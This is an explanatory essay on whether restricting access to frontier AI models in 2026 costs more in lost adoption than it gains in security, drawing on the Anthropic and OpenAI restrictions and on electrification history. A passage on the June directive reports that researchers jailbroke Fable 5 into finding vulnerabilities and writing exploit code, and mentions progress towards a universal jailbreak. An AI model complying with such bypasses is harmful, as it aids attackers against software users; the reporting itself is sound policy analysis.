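# Does restricting access to the most capable AI models cost more in lost adoption than it gains in security?

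## What is being restricted, by whom and for how long?

An access restriction is any rule, made by a government or a developer, that keeps some people from using an existing AI model. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave its strongest model only to organisations it had chosen. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited a new model to a short list of customers at the government's request.

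The people who impose these limits do so for security, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The objection comes largely from economic history. Technologies such as electricity brought most of their benefits after many people had adopted them and changed how they worked. If AI is similar, keeping the best models from most users may do more harm than good. The harm depends on how much better the withheld model is than what users can still get, and the security benefit depends on how long the restriction keeps the same capability from attackers.

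### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model that qualifies in spring may no longer qualify by autumn.

The strongest American models are *hosted*. The developer keeps the weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, on servers it controls, and users send prompts and receive answers over the internet. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can turn a customer away, filter the answers or shut the model down. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall them once they are released.

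People who lose access to a model usually have an alternative. Their *next-best model* is the strongest one they can still use. A *substitute* is another route to a comparable capability, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy or a model trained on the original's outputs (distillation). Attackers have next-best models and substitutes too.

A *general-purpose technology* is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology's use across firms, people and countries. *Complementary investment* is the spending on skills, data, software and reorganised work that a technology needs before it yields a return. For example, an insurer that rebuilds its claims department around an AI model spends far more on the rebuilding than on the model.

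Restriction can do economic damage in two ways. The *static cost* is the value users lose while they go without the model, as when a software team works more slowly for three weeks on an older one. The *dynamic cost* is the value lost later because restriction discouraged investment, learning or further invention. For example, the same team might decide never to build on a frontier model again in case the government switches it off. That loss begins after the restriction ends and does not appear in usage logs.

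### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in whom they shut out, in what they withhold and in how long they last.

| Kind | Who is shut out | What they lose | How long | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer holds a model back | Everyone except chosen partners | The whole model | Until the developer trusts its safeguards | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Trusted access | Anyone the developer has not vetted | The model, or only its sensitive functions | Open-ended, usually widening | Claude Mythos 5 |
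| Government review before release | At first, everyone except officials | The whole model | Up to 30 days, then a partner stage | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
| Limit by nationality | Foreign nationals, at home and abroad | Use of the hosted model | Until the government grants a licence or relents | Commerce directive, 12 June 2026 |
| Control on model weights | Foreign recipients | The parameter file, though not hosted use | As long as the rule stands | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 |

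The first two are not new. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to assess it, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats the 2026 programmes as the consolidation of that practice. But developers can now restrict access more selectively. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public version, Fable 5, comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On average this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users had something very close to the full model. Biologists and chemists lost much more than that average suggests, because Anthropic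 sent most requests in their fields to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, and planned a separate programme for a small number of vetted researchers.

Government review also differs between the European Union and the United States. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. In the United States, review is voluntary and takes place before release. It depends on a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers. RUSI considers this difference more important than government access itself.

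Washington's first attempt at a general rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last weeks, in January 2025. The rule capped exports of advanced chips country by country and extended export controls to model weights, in order to manage the technology's spread abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that it covered weights and not models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a rescission, while Mayer Brown describes it as a policy of non-enforcement. Thirteen months after dropping the rule, the same administration claimed a power over hosted models that the rule had not included.

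### April to July 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses. So it opened a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have access to a model before the public does. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

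Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a post of 2 June. It favoured organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was already vetting security researchers under a similar two-tier system.

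President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day, 2 June. The White House had postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of worries that the draft would hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by Taft, another law firm. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may select those partners together with officials. Because the 30 days come before the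 partner stage, the public could wait much longer than a month. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public on Tuesday 9 June, and Mythos 5, with its hacking safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model without a licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company wrote that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the limits were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

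The order did not bar American citizens and lawful permanent residents from using either model, but they lost access too, because the order took effect at once and Anthropic, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Checking the nationality of account holders would not have been enough, because many customers' own software calls the model through an API, and a foreign engineer in Chicago might trigger a call by opening an internal tool. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned corporate clients that any system routing prompts to a controlled model could create the same problem. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did competitors' models, so the shutdown was an unplanned test of how much the best model is worth compared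 with the alternatives.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it was the guarded version. The government could rely on knowing who the Mythos 5 users were, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5, and only its safeguards protected against misuse.

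Also on 26 June, OpenAI introduced its next models in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). At the government's request, it released Sol, the strongest, and two cheaper models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The group had roughly 20 partners, whom OpenAI did not name, according to the Associated Press report in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI expected to release the models more widely within weeks.

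Commerce lifted its controls on both Claude models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Accounts of the episode give its length as two weeks, 18 days or 19 days, depending on which period is counted. The first Mythos 5 users got permission 14 days after the directive, the controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days, after having had access to it for three.

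### The legal basis of the June directive

An *export control* is a legal limit on transferring a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It can apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which Commerce had applied one to a particular frontier model.

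Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

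Neither provision fits a hosted model easily. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. When the letter went out, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the department's authority to remote access. This suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that authority. Mayer Brown found the order's reach equally odd, because it used a provision tied to particular countries to impose a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person.

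Commerce's most plausible answer rests on distillation. A foreign laboratory that sends a model enough questions can train its own model on the replies, so access might slowly amount to a transfer of the technology. Anthropic itself has often accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. But as the Harvard Law Review essay observes, the regulations already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat with Fable 5 would not be an export just because somebody might distil the model from its answers.

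Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The reasons on each side

The government's case was that hostile actors might "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass the safeguards that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's own documents gave the worry some support. At launch the company reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress in a brief trial towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also conceded that probably nobody could rule such jailbreaks out. Officials who heard of a bypass three days after launch therefore had reason to ask whether others would follow.

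Anthropic replied that this bypass had unlocked nothing special, because every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It argued that if such a bypass justified restricting a model, no developer could release a new frontier model. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from it, but others shared its view. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the directive. If they are right, the June directive took a great deal away from ordinary users but did very little to hinder attackers, who could have got the same help elsewhere.

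The fix was modest compared with the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warning of jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing scheme, which makes the word "approve" striking.

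Part of the dispute was over procedure, where the positions were closer than they looked. Anthropic holds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it acts under a statute and on technical facts. Members of Congress had similar complaints about the process. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent by Rep. Liccardo's office on 18 June, asked who would decide whether access could resume and by what criteria. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI went along with its own limited preview but objected to the practice as a long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

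### What applies in December 2026

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order had called for, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it with industry to collect reports of software flaws, verify and rank them, and speed up the patches. The White House (2026) announced it as a scheme for finding and fixing flaws and did not mention control over who may use a model. Within days, CNBC's sources were saying that the administration now decided which organisations got the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed CNBC's report that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources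 disputed.

In August, officials finalised the testing framework that developers were supposed to volunteer for, but they still had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on the delay. Developers and customers outside the process therefore had no text from which to predict how long a given model might be held up. For a firm deciding whether to build on that model, this uncertainty could matter as much as the wait.

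On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duty, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and none of the four commitments determines who may use a model. The signatories acknowledged that lawmakers might later turn the measures into law, but the companies' promises do not depend on this.

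Day to day, then, developers do most of the restricting through their own vetting, and the government takes some part in it that neither side has fully described. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it was expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given security teams looser safeguards only on its Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October the programme has had three tiers, all of which include the company's most capable models, and Glasswing members are moving into the Specialized Access tier.

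Anthropic offers *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest of these models, only to organisations that have passed its vetting, and charges them $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the latest model in the guarded line. The gap between the two groups is narrower than in April, when the public had no version of Mythos Preview.

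## Why does a general-purpose technology pay off mainly through wide use?

Most of the value of a general-purpose technology depends on what its users do with it. An electric motor is useful only when connected to a machine, and an AI model only when someone uses it to work on something, such as an insurance claim or a piece of software. Economists have studied this pattern since the early 1990s, mostly with electricity and computers in mind, and their work is the main reason to think that withholding AI models could cost much more than the developer's lost sales.

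### A model of producers and users

The standard account comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; journal version 1995). In its model, one industry produces the technology and decides how good to make it. Many other industries apply it, and each decides how much to spend on inventions of its own, such as new products or redesigned processes. The key assumption is that each side's effort raises the return on the other's. A better motor makes it more worthwhile to redesign a factory, and improving the motor is worth more when many redesigned factories can use it.

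Neither the makers of a general-purpose technology nor the industries that use it collect the whole benefit of what they spend on it. When a factory owner redesigns a plant around electric motors, the motor maker gains extra sales, and when the motor maker improves the motor, factory owners keep part of the gain. Each compares its costs with only its own share of the benefit and so spends too little. The industries that use the technology also affect one another. If printers buy more motors, the maker has a stronger reason to improve them, and textile mills get better motors without paying the printers. Producers may also wait for demand while users wait for a better product, so both may invent too late as well as too little.

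A simplified version shows where an access restriction fits in. (The formulas and numbers are for illustration and are simpler than Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's.) Suppose *n* industries use the technology. Each chooses an amount of effort, *t*, at a cost of *t*²/2. The producer chooses how far to improve quality, *z*, at a cost of *kz*²/2. An industry's gross gain is (1 + *z*) × *t*. The producer gets a share *s* of that gain through its prices, and the industry keeps the rest. If each side does what is best for itself:

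- each industry chooses *t* = (1 − *s*)(1 + *z*)
- the producer chooses *z* = *s* × *n* × *t* / *k*

With ten industries, *k* = 20 and an even split of the gains, effort *t* is 0.57 and the quality improvement *z* is 0.14. A planner maximizing the total gain would choose *t* = 2 and *z* = 1. After all costs, the private choices yield a total gain of 4.7, compared with 10 for the planner's, so more than half of the potential value is lost even without restrictions on access.

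If five of the ten industries lose access, their gains disappear. Because *n* in the producer's equation also falls to five, the producer cuts its quality improvement to 0.07, and the five industries that still have access reduce their effort to 0.53. Each of those five generates about 13% less net value than before. The total falls by 55%, to 2.1.

The loss is much smaller if the excluded industries have a good alternative. If they can still buy the unimproved version (*z* = 0) on the same terms, each loses about a quarter of its net gain, and the total falls by 16%. This is closer to what happened in June, when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 but kept Opus 4.8.

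The length of a restriction also matters, because a producer decides how much to invest based on the sales it expects over years. An 18-day control barely changes *n*, but a standing policy of selling the best models only to vetted partners could change it a lot. The example also treats all industries as identical, though real ones differ. If the users who pass the vetting are those with the most to gain, a restriction does less economic harm than the number of excluded users suggests.

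### How American factories electrified

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard historical case. In the late 1980s, economists could not understand why productivity was growing so slowly while computers were spreading so quickly. David's *Computer and Dynamo* compares computers to the electric dynamo, which had also taken decades to affect measured productivity.

The engineering history explains the delay. In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the whole network turned from morning to night no matter how many machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have gone faster in another order. An engine breakdown could stop the whole plant.

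Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Most initially replaced only the steam engine. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned 1,200 looms through the existing pulleys. From the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 such motors. The last step was "unit drive", with a separate motor on every machine and no shafts.

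Engineers had expected electricity to save fuel, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so this saving came to less than 1% of total cost. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Once the drive shafts were gone, owners could place machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and stop one department without stopping the others. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

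So some manufacturers understood the advantages by 1901, but the national figures changed much later. The table combines Devine's figures with an estimate for 1919 from David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
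| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years to 1919, electricity went from almost nothing to half of all drive capacity, but output per hour rose by only 28%. In the next ten years it rose by 72%. David and Wright blame the delay mainly on the old factories. Plants built for steam still worked, so replacing them did not pay, and motors were less useful in old plants than in new ones. Electricity from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–17. In the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment, firms built new single-storey factories designed around a separate motor for each machine.

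Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, so the surge did not come from a few exceptional industries. One would expect this if the cause was a technology that all the groups used.

But the industries had more in common than electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. High schools were also producing more graduates who could learn new routines on the shop floor. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes and electricity, and do not try to estimate electricity's share.

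British factories electrified later but faster than American ones, and by the end of the 1930s they had about as much electric power. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37, well short of the 5% in American factories in the 1920s. Britain lacked some of the complements, including a school system that suited the new factories, though it also had an overvalued currency and shrinking export markets. The British case therefore weakens the simple claim that wide adoption brings high growth. It also suggests that latecomers can make up some lost time by copying a mature technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes.

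### The productivity J-curve

While firms are reorganising, official statistics can make a useful technology look useless because accountants mostly record spending on complementary investments, such as staff training and new procedures, as running costs or not at all. Yet the results of that spending last for years and produce income, as a building does (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018, *The Productivity J-Curve*).

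Suppose an insurer has 100 employees, each producing one unit of output a year. It moves some of them from handling claims to rebuilding the claims process around a new technology. Each year that one person spends rebuilding creates one unit of lasting value, which returns 20% in every later year.

| Year | Staff on claims | Staff rebuilding | Measured output | Unrecorded value built | Output with that value counted |
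|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 92 | 10 | 102 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 99 | 5 | 104 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 0 | 105 |

The insurer has 100 employees throughout, so its measured output per worker falls by 10% and later rises to 5% above where it started, which looks roughly like a J on a graph. Measured productivity is too low in year 1 because the insurer is producing as much as before, but a tenth of what it produces is an asset that nobody records. It is too high in year 4 because the extra 5 units are a return on 25 units of unrecorded capital, and a statistician who can't see that capital will attribute the extra output to greater efficiency. If the technology also makes the insurer more efficient, the right-hand side of the J rises further.

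If the government permanently withdraws the technology in year 4 and the new procedures are useless without it, measured output returns to 100, its year 0 level. The statistics then show no loss since year 0, although the insurer spent 25 units on an asset that is now worthless. If another supplier's model can take over, the insurer keeps most of the asset, because its trained staff and tidied data are still useful.

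The same logic applies to growth rates across an economy. Official figures understate productivity growth by roughly the hidden investment per visible dollar, times visible investment as a share of output, times the gap between the growth rates of investment and the capital stock. Suppose each visible dollar comes with three hidden ones, visible investment is 2% of output, investment grows by 30% a year and the stock grows by 10%. Then the figures understate growth by 3 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 1.2 percentage points a year. When investment grows more slowly than the stock, the figures overstate growth. In a steady state, the two grow at the same rate and the error disappears.

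To estimate hidden investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared American companies' stock-market values with the assets on their books. If investors value computer equipment at much more than it cost, the difference may reflect the training and reorganisation that came with it. After adjusting for intangibles linked to software and computer hardware, their revised estimate put the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure. They found "small but growing" effects for AI itself, but the data predate today's language models.

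The 15.9% figure depends on share prices being a good guide to hidden assets. A company may also be worth more than its books suggest because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and this method cannot easily separate these explanations. The J-curve is also hard to use for prediction, because a disappointing technology and a promising one in its investment phase can produce the same dip. Low productivity today is therefore no evidence of a boom to come. David and Wright made this point about computers in 1999, arguing that one could conclude from history that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge was guaranteed.

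The idea that a slump comes before the gains is older than the J-curve. Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, modelled growth as a series of cycles. In the first phase of each cycle, output grows slowly or even falls, and growth picks up only after enough complementary inputs exist.

### How long adoption has taken

The evidence from electrification covers one technology in one country, or two with Britain. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

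The date a technology arrives in a country does not tell us how much people there use it. A country with one telephone exchange and a country with a telephone in every home have both adopted the telephone. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore measures arrival and use separately, using data on 25 technologies and 139 countries. It plots each country's use of a technology over time, relative to the size of its economy. The curves have much the same shape, but some start later and some run lower. The sideways shift gives the *adoption lag*, and the vertical shift gives the *intensity of use*. Comin and Mestieri estimate the lag from how sharply a curve is still bending, because use rises steeply at first and then settles into a steady trend.

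| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use in the average country, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |
| All 25 technologies | | 42 years | 47% |

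Over two centuries, the lag between new technologies reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones shrank, but the gap in how intensively the two groups used them widened. In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of lags and intensity of use into a growth model, it reproduced about 75% of this increase in the income gap. In the model, late arrival explained much of the increase in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained it in the twentieth. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases his theory of national power on a related idea, that countries gain more from spreading general-purpose technologies widely than from inventing them first.

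The 75% comes from a model and does not show that more telephones would have made poor countries rich by themselves. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity differed, and their method gave plausible and precise lags for only 65% of country-technology pairs. Still, the distinction between when a technology arrives and how intensively it is used is useful for AI policy. An access restriction directly delays arrival. A delay of a few months is tiny next to the lags in the table, though less so next to the internet's six years. The historical evidence gives more reason to worry about a restriction that leads firms to use AI less deeply for years afterwards.

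Other evidence suggests that access to any one technology may not be the main obstacle to adoption. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries rank very similarly in adoption from one technology to the next. A country that is slow to adopt tractors tends to be slow to adopt telephones too. This suggests lasting differences between countries, perhaps in skills, finance or government, that would exist whether or not access to one AI model was restricted.

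More recent technologies arrive faster still. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to 31 technologies and finds average lags of 7 years for third-generation mobile networks and 2 years for the fourth generation. It also finds that developing countries now use mobile networks about as intensively as rich ones, or more so. However, its mobile data count the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so these figures are weak evidence about use. For the internet, where the data do measure use, the paper estimates that intensity in the average country is about 44% of the rich-country level.

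### Does the history fit AI?

One objection is that the industry producing a technology can generate much of the gains by itself. Between 1910 and 1920, American utilities built large central power stations and connected them over wide areas. The price of electricity fell, and factory owners benefited without inventing anything. Information technology may have depended even more on its producers. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) concluded that electricity was more widely adopted, but that information technology was more "revolutionary" and its price was still falling steeply. If AI is similar, rapid progress inside a few laboratories could deliver large benefits even with limited access.

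But cheaper power was valuable because factories bought it, and in the model above the return on improving the technology grows with the number of users. The objection is stronger where the producer is also a major user. AI companies use their own models to write software and do research, and they can keep doing so if a restriction applies only to outside customers. But a restriction like the June directive, which covered Anthropic's foreign employees, limits internal use.

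Others doubt the concept itself because so many things meet the usual definition. Scholars have proposed waterwheels, lasers, mass production and chemical engineering. David and Wright, who use the term themselves, worried that it was "getting out of hand", because history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. The label is also easiest to apply in hindsight, after a technology has succeeded. Arguing that AI must spread widely to pay off because it is a general-purpose technology would therefore be close to circular.

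The economic argument requires only that better models and users' own investments raise each other's value, which researchers can test directly for AI. If firms that retrain staff and reorganise work get much more from a better model than firms that do not, the argument applies to AI whether or not it counts as a general-purpose technology. If a better model helps everyone equally from the first day, most of the loss from a restriction ends when the restriction does.

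It is unclear whether AI will take as long to adopt as the dynamo did. Unlike a dynamo, an AI model can do some of the work of adapting a firm to use it, such as writing the software that connects it to the firm's systems, cleaning data and drafting training material for staff. In the insurer's example, if the model did half of the rebuilding, the firm would invest 12.5 units instead of 25, the dip would be shallower and the gains would start sooner.

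Faster adoption would make a restriction less harmful in some ways and more harmful in others. Firms would recover more quickly once they got the model back, and they would have less sunk investment at risk. But they would lose more in each month without it, because they would already be getting the benefits. And if the withheld model is the best one for helping firms adopt AI, they would have to reorganise with a weaker tool. In 1895 a factory owner could have gone a month without the best available motor and lost little, because the useful redesign of factories was decades away. If an AI system can help a firm reorganise in a few months, a month without it is a large part of the whole process.

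Adoption may not become that fast everywhere. Factories were slow to electrify in large part because their old plants still made money, and cleverer engineers would not have changed that. Managers have to decide who is responsible when an automated decision goes wrong, and employees and regulators may have to agree to the change. The internet reached the average country within six years, far sooner than electricity did, but its use there, relative to Western countries, was no more intensive than electricity's had been.

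## Is access to the best model what holds adoption back?

Three-quarters of American workplaces report no use of AI, and most of the others use it for only a few things. Access restrictions therefore probably matter less for most firms, because a firm that has not yet made use of last year's models loses little by waiting a few weeks for this year's. This argument is much less convincing for the small group of people and companies that get most of the value from AI, or when a restriction has no end date.

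### How many people use AI at work

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of establishments now say yes, and 28.2% expect to be using AI within six months. An insurer that runs its claims department on AI and a café owner who asked a chatbot to describe the menu could both answer yes. Each business counts once, whatever its size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine.

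The Bureau has changed its question twice, so comparisons over long periods are unreliable. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Since October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", which may confuse some respondents. Between those two changes, AI use among the largest firms rose from about 30% to about 40%.

Other surveys give higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report on the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a random sample of American employees. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed a larger sample of workers, recruited online rather than at random. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues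 (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, looked more closely at the Census data from last winter.

| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg | US businesses, one answer each | Any business function, past two weeks | 25% |
| Census Bureau, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US businesses, last winter, weighted by number of employees | The same | 32% (18% unweighted) |
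| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels of organisations | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Lazer and colleagues | 20,275 US workers | Use for work at least monthly | 45% |
| Gallup | US employees | A few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees | Daily | 16% |

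McKinsey's figure is probably the least representative. Davis and colleagues warn in a Hoover Institution paper that nobody can be sure that respondents to paid internet surveys are really executives or know the answers. The Census Bureau samples 1.2 million businesses, but only about 10% responded last winter, and firms that like AI may have been more or less likely to answer than others.

Adoption also varies by country. In the four-country survey, the share of firms using AI ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before any of the restrictions described earlier, so something other than access to models produced the gap. In Canada, 19.2% of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the second quarter of 2026, up from 6.1% two years earlier,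 as Agyekum (2026) notes in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* That wording resembles the narrower question that the Census Bureau dropped, so Canada may not be behind the United States.

### How far work has changed

Most firms that use AI use it lightly. Among the American firms that used AI last winter, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Bonney and colleagues also asked what employees did with generative AI, and the most common answers were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

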